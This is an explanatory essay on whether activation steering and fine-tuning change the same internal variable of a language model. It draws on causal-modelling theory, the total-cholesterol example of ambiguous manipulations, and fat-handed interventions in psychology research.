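# Whether activation steering and fine-tuning intervene on the same variable inside a model

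## What steering and fine-tuning change, and what it means to set a variable

Activation steering and fine-tuning both change how a trained language model behaves. Steering edits some of the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing text. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes the stored numbers it uses in every run. Researchers use both methods to raise or lower a single property of the output, such as honesty or tone, and often treat a result from one as evidence about the other.

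Suppose an engineer wants a model that answers email in a relaxed style to sound more formal. She makes two copies. In one, she adds a vector (a fixed list of numbers) to the model's internal state each time it runs. She fine-tunes the other on a few thousand formal letters. Readers then rate the two copies as equally formal. These ratings can't show whether she changed the same thing in both copies or two different things that both produce a formal tone. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) point out in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* that the same answer need not come from the same computation.

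The steered copy, at least, is easy to produce. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), steering towards a formal tone scored an average of 98.2% across nine models, compared with 99.2% for asking for that tone in the prompt. An informal tone was much harder to produce, with steering scoring 48.1% and prompting 41.5%. Steering can also change tone while leaving other properties of the text mostly intact. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) steered a Llama model towards tones such as formal, casual and restrained. Blind judges preferred the steered text for its match to the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of the outputs kept the positive or negative sentiment that the prompt had requested.

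### Activations and steering vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. At every token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, usually several thousand numbers long. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The vector's value at one layer and one token position is called an activation, and it changes with the input. The weights are the numbers inside each layer that determine what the layer adds for a given vector, and they stay fixed once training ends.

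Steering changes an activation h into

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and the number α sets how hard to push. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the rest of the process: the weights stay as they were, and the remaining layers process the shifted state as they would any other.

Researchers most often compute the vector v by subtraction. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used 100 pairs of short sentences that differ only in the last word, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". They recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence, subtracted one from the other within each pair, averaged the 100 differences, and rescaled the result to length one so that α alone sets the strength. For formality, the pairs would be formal and colloquial wordings of the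 same content. Researchers can also train v directly, adjusting it until the model behaves as they want.

The average difference in activations can be far from the difference for any particular sentence. Du and colleagues wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events, each in several tones and for several kinds of reader. When they averaged the positive-minus-negative differences for each tone or readership, the averages pointed in nearly the same direction (median cosine similarity 0.953 to 0.975, where 1 means the same direction). But for a single pair of texts, that shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference, and part of the remainder varied systematically with tone. A steering vector built this way therefore reflects what many rewritings have in common, but omits most of how the activations change when someone rewrites a particular sentence.

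### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning works on the weights. In the notation of Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, it replaces a weight matrix W with W + δW, where δW is whatever the further training has learned. Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper and very common form that restricts each δW to the product of two thin matrices. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) writes the edited layer as

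x(W + α·w₁w₂ᵀ)

where x is the layer's input and w₁ and w₂ are the thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning has about 16.8 million numbers to adjust. LoRA with thin matrices eight columns wide has 65,536.

In that formula, the weight change multiplies the layer's input, so what it adds to the residual stream depends on what the model is reading, whereas a plain steering vector adds the same v whatever the text. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) converts LoRA changes into steering vectors. The shift that a LoRA change produces varies with the prompt, so the shift had to be averaged over a sample of prompts to get a single vector. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape and steering to deflecting one path across it.

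### Causal models and ideal interventions

To ask whether two edits change the same thing, one needs an account of what changing a thing amounts to. Philosophers and statisticians have one, and it starts from the causal model: a set of variables, plus an equation for each variable that depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates it with a gas grill:

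- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the knob at 3 (high) and everything else at 1 (on), the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. Intervening on the flame means replacing its equation with Flame = 1. In the physical world, this corresponds to somebody pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3, because the intervention changes the flame's effects without changing its causes.

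Real interventions are messier than crossing out a line, so James Woodward, a philosopher of science, set conditions for an ideal intervention on a variable X to reveal its effect on an outcome Y. As Dong summarises them in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, the intervention completely determines X, overriding its usual causes. It affects Y only through X, and it is statistically independent of anything else that affects Y by another route. A drug trial illustrates all three conditions. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so wealth and age don't influence the choice. The control group gets a placebo because swallowing a pill can help a patient through expectation alone, regardless of the drug.

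The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* adds a requirement that is important for comparing steering with training. The claim "if X were set to x, Y would be y" is true only if every intervention that sets X to x, within the circumstances the model covers, leads to Y = y. The claim is false if two such interventions lead to different values of Y.

### Replacing a value, shifting it, or changing its equation

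Crossing out an equation is the most drastic way to intervene. Eberhardt and Scheines's *Interventions and Causal Inference* contrasts it with milder ones, using income as the example. An experimenter could in principle assign people's incomes at random, and then education and family background would no longer affect income. Or the experimenter could give everyone an extra $10,000 a year, and incomes would rise but still depend on education and family background as before. A more thorough reform might double the pay gained from each year of schooling, which changes the dependence itself. If the original equation is X = f(causes), then replacing the value gives X = c, shifting it gives X = f(causes) + c, and changing the equation gives X = g(causes) for some new function g, with a shift as the simplest case.

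All of these interventions are possible in a language model. Researchers replace a value when they overwrite an activation with one recorded on a different input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write this as do(h := h̃) in *Position*, using the notation of causal inference. Steering usually shifts the value by adding a constant, so the activation still depends on the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the equations that compute the activations, since the weights are their coefficients, and it usually does so in many layers at once.

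Neither steering nor fine-tuning satisfies Woodward's first condition, because neither cuts the edited variable off from its usual causes. Dong does not think this disqualifies an intervention, and the income example supports his view. An economist can learn a lot about how income affects health by giving people an extra $10,000. But the intervention would spoil the experiment if it also affected health by another route, for instance if the money came with free medical care. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed.

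### Why the question needs a higher-level variable

Suppose the causal model of the network has one variable for each activation, with the weights as coefficients. Then the engineer's steering vector shifts one set of variables, while her training run changes equations throughout the network. We can tell without an experiment that these are different interventions, and the same would be true of nearly any steering vector and any training run.

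That answer depends partly on where the engineer stores her vector. In most transformers, she could save it as a bias, a constant term among the weights, and the model would produce exactly the same text. Her steering would then be a weight edit. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* notes that a steering vector is similar to a form of fine-tuning that trains only a bias, though the two usually act at slightly different points in a layer.

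Comparing the finished text doesn't help either. Both edits made the text more formal, but the engineer ensured that when she chose how strongly to apply each one.

The question is meaningful at an intermediate level. Suppose the model represents how formal its reply should be, and that the prompt influences this representation, which in turn influences the reply's wording, greeting and perhaps length. This variable, formality, would be a feature, meaning a property that the model is thought to represent internally. If it exists, it is made up of many activations, as a room's temperature is made up of the motion of molecules. Steering and fine-tuning might or might not both change this variable. Whether a network contains such a variable can be tested, and the formal theory of causal abstraction states what must hold between the simple model that includes formality and the detailed model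 of the network's activations.

Moving up a level, from activations to formality, raises two complications. An edit can change formality only by changing the activations that constitute it, so the route through those activations should not count as bypassing formality. Dong, following Woodward, amends the second condition for an ideal intervention to allow for this. The second complication, which is harder to deal with, is that different arrangements of activations might produce the same level of formality but have different consequences, just as different mixtures of cholesterol can give the same total reading. An edit that sets only the level of formality is then an ambiguous manipulation.

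Ostermann and colleagues hold that steering methods meet the criteria for causal interventions because they "target specific causal variables" and alter them in controlled ways. But they also warn that models often encode several concepts in overlapping activations, so a vector aimed at one attribute may also change others. If so, researchers have to show separately for each vector that it targets a specific variable.

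### Three checks

The first check is whether both edits give the feature the same value on the same inputs. Comparing averages isn't enough, because two edits can have the same average effect and still differ on individual inputs. Suppose requests are graded from 0 to 2 by how formal they are, and the unedited model's internal formality equals the grade. Steering adds 1, so requests of grade 0, 1 and 2 produce formality of 1, 2 and 3. Training instead doubles the model's responsiveness, which gives 0, 2 and 4. Both copies average 2, so a benchmark that reports average tone would score them the same, although they differ on every request except those of grade 1. No value of α would make them match on all three grades.

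Measuring the value is also difficult. Steering increases the activation's projection onto the steering vector v by exactly α (if v has length one), whether or not the model uses the change. A fair measurement therefore has to come from something else, such as a detector built on different examples or the state of a later layer. Fine-tuning adds another problem, because it may have changed what later layers do with that direction.

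The size of a steering edit also matters. Shih and colleagues compared two working steering vectors with the natural activation change, which is the difference that an ordinary change of input makes to the same activation. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change. At those lengths, they produced 54% and 82% of the effect of a reference edit, but they did very little when scaled down to natural size. Edits this large are hard to describe as giving a feature one of its normal values.

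The check on effects compares off-target outcomes, meaning anything the model does other than the behaviour the edit was meant to change. If the steered copy writes longer replies and makes more arithmetic mistakes, the check tests whether the trained copy does the same, and to the same degree. Off-target outcomes can be very different from the target behaviour. Zeng and colleagues took a vector for formal as against colloquial language and added it while the same model was generating images, and the people and rooms came out looking more formal. A copy trained on formal letters would not necessarily show this effect, because Zeng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which changes to a model's knowledge on the text side mostly failed to appear in its images.

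If steering and fine-tuning set formality to the same value but produce different off-target outcomes, they violate the rule that every way of setting X to x must lead to the same Y. At least one edit may have changed something besides formality, which a narrower edit would fix. Or "formality" may group together internal states that have different effects, which only a better choice of variable would fix.

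The path check tests whether each edit acts only through the feature. Even if both edits agree on values and effects, one may produce those effects by another route. For example, a model fine-tuned on formal letters learns stock phrases as well as formality, so it might open every email with "Dear Sir" without using its internal formality feature. To test for this, a researcher can apply each edit while holding the feature at its old value. In the fine-tuned copy, this means lowering formality to its level before fine-tuning and checking whether the replies become less formal. If they stay formal, fine-tuning changed them by another route.

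All the language-model cases that follow have to face these three checks, and a case may well pass one and fail another.

Steering takes less compute than training and is faster and easier to undo, so researchers might steer a model towards a trait and use the side effects to predict what training for that trait will do. This prediction is justified to the extent that both edits set the same feature to similar values and act through it. If training acts through a different route, it may have side effects that the steering experiment did not reveal.

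Explanation is also at stake. Researchers who find a vector that produces a behaviour often say that the corresponding feature is why a trained model behaves that way. Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard, using refusal (a model declining a request) as their example. Overwriting an activation can show that an edit at that point changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the point is *the* refusal mechanism. Likewise, steering with the engineer's vector shows that raising formality inside the model is one way to get formal email. To find out whether her training run worked that way, she has to experiment on the trained copy.

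## Total cholesterol: a variable that can be set in two ways

Doctors once measured blood cholesterol as a single total, and a high total seemed to cause heart attacks. Researchers later found that the total combined low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, with high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. Two diets can therefore bring a patient to the same total but have opposite effects on the risk of heart disease.

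In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) used a small hypothetical model of total cholesterol to show that the way someone sets a variable often matters. They call a manipulation ambiguous when setting a variable to a value doesn't determine the values of the underlying variables that make it up.

### Two diets with the same reading

In the model, HDL and LDL are each either high or low, independently of each other. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%. Total cholesterol is defined as low when both are low, medium when only one is high, and high when both are high. Multiplying the percentages gives the share of people with each combination.

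| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.08 | 0.3 |

The rate of heart disease in the whole population is

0.48 × 0.4 + 0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.484

and the rate among people with a medium reading is

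(0.012 + 0.256) / 0.44 ≈ 0.61

Suppose a doctor puts patients on a diet that brings their total cholesterol to medium. Their risk will be 0.1 if the diet leaves them with high HDL and low LDL, and 0.8 if it leaves them with low HDL and high LDL. The observed risk of 0.61 is an average over people who reached medium without treatment, about 73% of whom have the harmful combination, so it does not predict the patients' risk in either case.

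A randomised trial doesn't resolve the ambiguity if it records only total cholesterol and heart disease. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns 1,000 people to a diet that produces low HDL and high LDL, and another 1,000 to no change in diet. It should expect about 800 cases of heart disease in the first group and 484 in the second, and will conclude that medium cholesterol is dangerous. A second hospital, whose diet produces high HDL and low LDL, should expect about 100 cases against 484 and will recommend medium cholesterol to everyone. Both hospitals randomised correctly and are right about their own diets, but neither can tell from its results that another diet might have the opposite effect. Recruiting more patients would only make each hospital more confident in its estimate. A third diet that gave 45% of patients the protective combination and the rest the harmful one would appear to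 have no effect on heart disease.

Only medium cholesterol is ambiguous. Low and high cholesterol can each come about in just one way, so a trial comparing them would find rates of 0.4 and 0.3 whichever diets the hospital used. Other hospitals could repeat that trial many times without discovering the problem with medium.

### When both ways have the same effect

In their second example, Spirtes and Scheines change only the figures for heart disease. The risk is now 0.1 at low cholesterol, 0.8 at high, and 0.3 at medium regardless of which of the two substances is high. They call such an effect determinate because it is the same however the variable got its value.

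The two diets still aren't interchangeable, because the model also includes Disease 1, which depends only on HDL, and Disease 2, which depends only on LDL.

| How the patient reached medium | Heart disease | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high HDL, low LDL | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| low HDL, high LDL | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A cardiologist who cares only about hearts can treat the two diets as equivalent, but a specialist in Disease 1 who did so would harm many patients. A claim that the diets do the same thing is therefore incomplete unless it names the outcome. Dong concludes that the ambiguity about heart disease is no reason to stop using total cholesterol to study other outcomes, since its effect on those may be definite.

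The extra diseases can also reveal the ambiguity to a researcher who has never heard of HDL but has records on Disease 1. In the first example, among people with medium total cholesterol, those with Disease 1 are more likely to have high HDL. Their rate of heart disease is 36%, compared with 77% for those without Disease 1. From this difference, the researcher could discover that total cholesterol leaves out something important about the heart. In the second example, the rate is 30% in both groups.

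Spirtes and Scheines use patterns of this kind to decide what a researcher can infer without an experiment. If manipulations may be ambiguous, the researcher can't infer how cholesterol affects heart disease from the data in the first example. The researcher can in the second example, where setting cholesterol to a given level would produce the same rate of heart disease as the one observed at that level.

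The second example works only if two probabilities match exactly. The usual methods for inferring causes from data assume that such coincidences don't happen, and Spirtes and Scheines had to relax that assumption to allow for determinate effects. Nobody would ever establish an exact match with real patients, so whether an effect counts as determinate depends on how large a difference the researcher is prepared to ignore.

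### Four answers to one question

What, then, does setting total cholesterol to medium do to the risk of heart disease? Spirtes and Scheines consider four possible answers:

- The full range of results, which here means 0.1 or 0.8.
- An average, weighted by how likely each way of reaching medium is.
- "Can't tell."
- One of the results, such as 0.1, with no mention of the other.

They regard the last answer as misleading, and it is the one a randomised trial produces. The range is the most informative answer, but only someone who already knows about HDL and LDL can give it.

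The average is less useful than it looks because it depends on which diets doctors prescribe, even if each diet's effect on the body stays the same. It is 0.45 if both kinds of diet are equally likely and 0.61 if treatment reproduces the mixture found in the population.

Answering "can't tell" can avoid a confident error. Diseases 1 and 2 are statistically independent, although each is correlated with total cholesterol. If cholesterol caused either disease, the two diseases would normally be correlated. If we assume that manipulations are unambiguous, we therefore conclude that setting total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1. But raising a patient's total cholesterol from low to medium through HDL increases the risk of Disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9. If we allow for ambiguity, the answer is "can't tell" rather than "no effect".

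### Three ways for an intervention to be ill-defined

Ambiguity about the underlying variables is only one reason experiments on "the same" variable disagree. Dong calls an intervention well-defined for a given study if the effect of interest would be definite under a conceivable ideal intervention, and if researchers can work out that effect, directly or indirectly, from the intervention they actually have. Dong offers this as a rough characterisation because much depends on the study's aim and the available data. It is mainly useful for separating failures that need different remedies.

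Total cholesterol is what Dong calls a heterogeneous variable, meaning that even ideal interventions that set it to the same value can lead to significantly different results. The remedy is to replace it with HDL and LDL. Statistical adjustment won't solve the problem, since no outside factor is distorting the comparison. Holding HDL fixed while changing the total won't solve it either, because that just changes LDL.

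A variable can also be heterogeneous because its effect depends on the surroundings. Two habitats may have the same biodiversity, but one may be much more stable because its species interact differently. In such cases researchers can keep the variable and compare only habitats with similar interactions. Dong doesn't always recommend the finest-grained variables, since coarse ones are easier to measure and apply more widely, and probably every high-level variable is heterogeneous to some degree. Most people would accept an effect that varies between 0.29 and 0.31 in exchange for a simpler model, but few would accept one that varies between 0.1 and 0.8.

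Contested concepts such as race raise a different problem. To say what would happen if a person's race were different, one has to decide what the change would involve. It might mean different genes (though probably no set of gene variants picks out a race), a different upbringing, or, if race is a matter of descent, different ancestors. More data won't settle this, because the disagreement is about what race is. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi suggested imagining a society whose two racial groups are alike in everything else that affects wages, so that only race could cause a wage gap. Dong replies that race in such a society may no longer be what anyone wanted to study, and advises against using race as a cause unless someone can remove the ambiguity.

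In Dong's third kind of case, the variable is fine and has a definite effect, but the available intervention isn't ideal. Researchers should keep the variable and look for a way to correct the estimate. If they can't find one, the intervention remains ill-defined for their purposes, although the variable may still be useful to someone with better data.

### Obesity and the consistency requirement

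Epidemiologists have argued over whether obesity belongs in that third group. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman, whose 2008 paper Dong discusses, hold that an intervention is well-defined only if every version of setting X to x leads to roughly the same distribution of outcomes. They consider two trials that reduce obesity, one through exercise and the other through diet, and expect fewer deaths in the exercise trial. Obesity would then violate this consistency requirement, and they suggest that research meant to guide policy should study lifestyle behaviours instead.

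The statistician Paul Holland had proposed an even stricter rule, that something can be a cause only if it could in principle be a treatment in an experiment. Diets and drugs meet this condition, but obesity and race don't. Dong objects that the rule excludes every attribute of a person or thing, including mass and chemical composition, whose effects scientists routinely study.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl replied to Hernán and Taubman in 2018. He defines the effect of obesity as the result of an idealised operation, written do(obesity = x), that changes obesity and nothing else. In his view, diets and exercise programmes are imperfect substitutes for this operation, so they can give different results even if obesity has a single definite effect. Pearl also separates policy questions from scientific ones. A health minister deciding whether to subsidise gyms needs to know the effects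 of exercise, whether or not they come through weight loss, while a physiologist may want to know what excess fat does to the body, however it got there.

Dong largely agrees with Pearl about obesity, but thinks Pearl is too quick to treat race the same way. Cholesterol is a problem for Pearl's approach too, because do(total cholesterol = medium) doesn't specify whether HDL or LDL is the high one. It is as ambiguous as the doctor's instruction. An operation that changes only X has a definite result only if X is a suitable variable.

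Dong considers the consistency requirement weak because it detects a symptom with more than one possible cause. The exercise trial may have fewer deaths because exercise improves health in ways unrelated to fat. If researchers know the size of that benefit, they can subtract it, and the two trials may then show the same effect of obesity. Alternatively, different patterns of fat loss may affect health differently. Obesity would then resemble total cholesterol, and subtraction wouldn't help. Only research on fat tissue can establish which explanation is true, and Dong points out that Hernán and Taubman don't address the question.

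For the minister, though, the requirement seems right as it stands. People who need to know what a programme will do can't wait for physiologists to separate its effects, and an instruction to "reduce obesity" doesn't specify a programme.

### What makes a variable a good choice

Replacing total cholesterol with HDL and LDL is easy once somebody has discovered them. Before that, researchers need some idea of what makes a variable better. Woodward, whose conditions define an ideal intervention, has proposed several criteria. Interventions on a variable should be well-defined, and researchers should be able to set each variable in a model independently of the rest. Relations between variables should be stable, meaning that they continue to hold when background conditions change. Other things equal, a model is better if it has few causal links and uses variables that people can measure and manipulate.

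Total cholesterol is unstable in the first example. Suppose that in another country the frequencies are swapped, with HDL high in 40% of people and LDL in 20%. The proportions with low, medium and high total cholesterol stay the same, and each combination of HDL and LDL carries the same risk. But the rate of heart disease at medium total cholesterol is now 0.29 instead of 0.61. Doctors who knew only the total would have to conclude that cholesterol affects heart disease differently there.

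Woodward also asks for proportionality, which means that a cause should be just specific enough for its effect. The standard example, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, is a pigeon that has been trained to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet target. "The target was red" seems a better explanation than "the target was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at any other red too. By this standard, total cholesterol is a good cause of heart disease in the second example, where it makes no difference how the total divides between HDL and LDL, and a poor cause of Disease 1.

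*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) argues that these criteria exclude much less than they appear to. Woodward's formal version of proportionality requires the values of the cause to match the values of the effect one to one. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "cyan" meets this requirement, since the pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan. The requirement therefore gives no reason to prefer red.

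Requiring the cause's values to cover every way the effect might come about or fail to would rule out scarlet and cyan, but it would also rule out red. The pigeon would also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with electricity, so the best variable would have the values "red target or food or tickling or electrical stimulation" and "none of these". Ecologists could no longer explain a shortage of rabbits by an increase in foxes. They would have to cite "foxes or floods or hunters or rabbit influenza or earthquakes".

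Franklin-Hall shows that requiring stability does not rule out the long list either. The list depends on more background conditions than a simpler variable does. For instance, a red target works only in the light, and food may need moving air to carry its smell. But these conditions can be written into the variable itself. The result ("red target in good light, or food in moving air, or ...") satisfies all the criteria at once, although no scientist would use it.

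Franklin-Hall argues that the trouble arises because Woodward's theory accepts anything with at least two possible values as a variable. Franklin-Hall considers two kinds of restriction. The first limits explanations to metaphysically natural properties, but Franklin-Hall suspects that philosophers would end up copying their list of these properties from science. The second is pragmatic. John Campbell, for example, prefers variables that people can already control, such as what they say to somebody whose behaviour they want to change.

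Franklin-Hall's objection is about what makes an explanation good, but it also shows that it is easy to construct a variable with a determinate effect. "Red target or food or tickling" has a determinate effect on pecking because she combined things that all make the pigeon peck. It would have no determinate effect on the pigeon's hunger an hour later, which would depend on whether the pigeon got food. A determinate effect on the outcome used to construct a variable is therefore weak evidence that the variable is a good one. Other outcomes are a much better test, as Disease 1 was for cholesterol.

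### Whether there is a correct set of variables

All of this assumes that it is clear what changing one variable and leaving the others alone means. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, shows that this depends on the description. Take two particles on a line at positions P₁ and P₂, with no influence on each other. The same facts can be expressed with two other variables:

C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂

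Anyone who knows C and D can calculate the positions, so no information is lost. If P₁ is 2 and P₂ is 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes one variable in the original description but two in the new one, since C falls to 3 and D to 6. Conversely, lowering C to 4 while keeping D at 8 requires moving both particles, the first from 2 to 0 and the second from 3 to 4.

Most people would call the positions the real variables and C and D a contrivance, and Spirtes agrees that there is a reason to do so here, because the particles are in separate places and a person can push one without touching the other. Many sciences have no such guide. Inflation and gross domestic product, for example, aren't located in different parts of a country. Spirtes also wouldn't be surprised by a drug that changed total cholesterol without changing the difference between the two kinds. For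 somebody studying that drug, the total and the difference would be the natural variables.

Leaving variables out makes the problem worse. Suppose two switches can each be up or down, and an experimenter records only whether they match. Flipping either switch can produce a mismatch. If the experimenter also recorded one switch and held it fixed, "make them differ" would mean flipping the other. If neither is recorded, the instruction has no definite meaning, and Spirtes notes that nothing in a randomised experiment would indicate this.

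*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt 2016) extends the argument to linear models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. The title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Speakers who used "grue" as a basic word could describe everything we can, and would find our word "green" artificial. Eberhardt asks whether the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler systems, can identify the right causal variables when observation can't. The difficulty of telling the descriptions apart is quite general in these models, although Eberhardt leaves open whether this holds when the noise changes at every time step.

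In practice, researchers break the tie with knowledge from outside the model, such as which quantities they can set separately and which relations have held up in other populations. Language model researchers have an advantage over doctors because they can set the underlying activations directly, but they still have to decide which combinations of activations to count as one variable.

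## Treatments for depression: interventions that change several things at once

A man with depression believes that he is a failure. Over twelve weekly sessions of cognitive therapy, his therapist helps him test this belief against his own experience. At the end he believes it less and is less depressed. But he also sleeps better, sees friends more often and feels more hopeful, so it isn't clear that the change in belief is what helped. Behavioural activation, which encourages patients to do more of what they find rewarding and doesn't target beliefs, works about as well.

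An ideal intervention on the belief would affect his depression only through the belief. A fat-handed intervention also changes other causes of the outcome that don't lie on the path from the target to the outcome. Bailey, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference on human behaviour*, give the example of a new diet that changes a person's intake of both calories and vitamins. Both affect body mass index, so a researcher can't attribute the result to calories alone.

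Whether an intervention is fat-handed depends on the outcome. If therapy also made the man more punctual, this would matter only if punctuality affected his depression. It also depends on why the other things changed. If he sleeps better because he no longer lies awake going over his failures, better sleep is one of the ways the belief affects his mood, but if it's because the therapist told him to stop drinking coffee at night, therapy is affecting his mood through sleep separately from the belief.

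Unlike total cholesterol, the man's belief may be a good variable, and the problem may be only that the therapy changes other things along with it.

Psychology often has both problems. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, discusses the symptom "impaired concentration", a term patients use to mean that they go blank, are interrupted by intrusive thoughts or drift off topic. These probably have different causes and effects. A drug that improved concentration by stopping intrusive thoughts might do nothing for a patient who goes blank, even if it worked precisely.

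### Why it is hard to change one state of mind

Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that fat-handed interventions are likely to be the normal case in psychology. Eronen and Bringmann (2021) give much of the reasoning in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*. To learn whether one mental state causes another, researchers have to change the first without affecting the second in some other way. But they can't set a thought or a feeling directly. They have to use instructions, tasks or other stimuli, which rarely change only one thing. For example, researchers currently can't make people feel a loss of control without also changing their motivation, attention or anxiety.

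Researchers might accept this if they could see what else had changed, but they measure mental states through questionnaires and behaviour, which are weak measures. Eronen holds that a measurement is valid only if the thing being measured causes the reading. If intrusive thoughts cause one patient's answers about concentration and blankness causes another's, the questionnaire doesn't measure a single state. Researchers then can't use it to tell how much a treatment changed concentration, or whether it changed something else instead.

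A trial's result for a group may also not hold for the individuals in it. Random assignment balances the other causes between treated and untreated patients, which is the closest psychologists can get to holding them fixed. But it balances them only on average, and the average effect may not match the effect on any one patient. *Direct Cause*, by Eberhardt, gives a small model of this problem. Translated to a treatment, half the patients have a hidden trait. The treatment raises the chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.8 in patients without the trait and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 in patients with it. The recovery rate is 50% in both arms of the trial, so the treatment appears to have no effect.

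Research on ego depletion illustrates the argument. The original theory held that self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just resisted a plate of cookies should give up sooner on a difficult puzzle. Hundreds of studies seemed to support this, but a replication across many laboratories found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero. Eronen and Bringmann point out that even a large effect would not have established the theory, because resisting cookies may also make people frustrated or less motivated. A rival theory explains the effect through motivation and attention rather than a limited resource. Researchers also tested a letter-crossing task that many of these studies had used to deplete self-control, and found no evidence that it affected self-control.

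Eronen and Bringmann exempt from their criticism experiments that manipulate something external, such as a drug or teaching materials, and track its psychological effects. A good trial can therefore show that cognitive therapy relieves depression, though not that it does so by changing beliefs. Bailey and colleagues note that if a programme improves health by making people happier, its designers can save years by refining it to raise happiness instead of waiting for the health results. But if happiness is the wrong intermediate variable, those refinements may not improve health at all.

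### Combining treatments and measuring their side effects

Bailey and colleagues recommend comparing interventions that are likely to have different side effects, and measuring and reporting those side effects. Suppose two treatments each weaken the belief "I am a failure," improve sleep, and lower a patient's depression score by 8 points.

| Treatment | Fall in strength of belief | Extra sleep per night | Fall in depression score |
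|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points | 1 hour | 8 points |
| B | 4 points | 2 hours | 8 points |

A researcher who ignored sleep would conclude from treatment A that each point of belief is worth 0.8 points of depression, and from treatment B that it is worth 2. The disagreement is a sign that something is wrong. If the effects simply add up, and b and s stand for the effects of one point of belief and one hour of sleep, then

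10b + s = 8 and 4b + 2s = 8

which gives b = 0.5 and s = 3. Two fat-handed treatments have together produced an estimate that neither could provide alone.

The calculation works only if the treatments affect depression through belief and sleep alone. If both treatments also give patients an hour a week with a sympathetic listener, the listener's effect is a third unknown, and there are still only two equations. The treatments must also change belief and sleep in different proportions. A treatment that weakened the belief by 20 points and added two hours of sleep would not help alongside treatment A, because it would simply double both of A's effects. Agreement between treatments is therefore weak evidence when they share their side effects.

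Another option is to hold the side variable fixed, for instance by comparing only patients whose sleep didn't change. This is risky if the target also affects the side variable. In Bailey and colleagues' example of happiness and health, if happy people sleep better and good sleep keeps them healthy, controlling for sleep removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. But sleep may also affect both happiness and health, in which case not controlling for it inflates the estimate. Probably both are true, so neither choice gives the right answer without further information. The equations above have the same limitation, since 0.5 leaves out any effect the belief has through sleep.

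### Soft interventions as evidence

Therapy also differs from an ideal intervention because it doesn't take full control of the belief. The man's upbringing and job still influence what he thinks of himself. Eberhardt calls such interventions soft, and calls an intervention surgical if it cuts the variable off from its usual causes. Steering and fine-tuning are usually soft. Eronen (2018) describes psychological interventions as both soft and fat-handed, and says there are no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions.

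Researchers can handle softness alone with an instrumental variable, a tool economists often use. An instrumental variable influences the cause and has no other connection to the outcome. Random assignment to a treatment can serve as one. If assignment to treatment A lowers depression by 8 points and the belief by 10, the researcher divides 8 by 10 and gets an effect of 0.8 per point, even though the treatment never fully controlled the belief. But the true figure in the example is 0.5. The method is valid only if assignment affects depression solely through the belief, and a fat-handed treatment also affects depression in other ways.

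Soft interventions can reveal effects that surgical ones miss. In Eberhardt's main example, x affects z both directly and through an intermediate variable y. The direct effect operates in only one set of circumstances, where x raises the probability of z from 0.8 to 0.9 in 60% of cases and lowers it to 0.65 in the other 40%. The average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.8, so the direct effect cancels out. No experiment that randomises x, y or z, alone or in pairs, can detect it. Randomising y cuts y off from the hidden factor that distinguishes the two kinds of case. A suitable soft intervention on y preserves that link and changes the mixture of cases at a given value of y, so the effects no longer cancel.

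But Eberhardt is cautious about relying on soft interventions in general. An experimenter can set everyone's income to $40,000 without knowing what normally determines income, but many soft interventions require changing how a variable responds to one particular combination of causes, which is hard without knowing the causes. It can also be unclear what counts as the *same* soft intervention on two different systems. Setting a variable to 3 is the same intervention in both, but changing one coefficient in an equation may have no counterpart in a system whose equation has different coefficients. Eberhardt accepts that some soft interventions are clear enough, such as giving everyone an extra $5,000.

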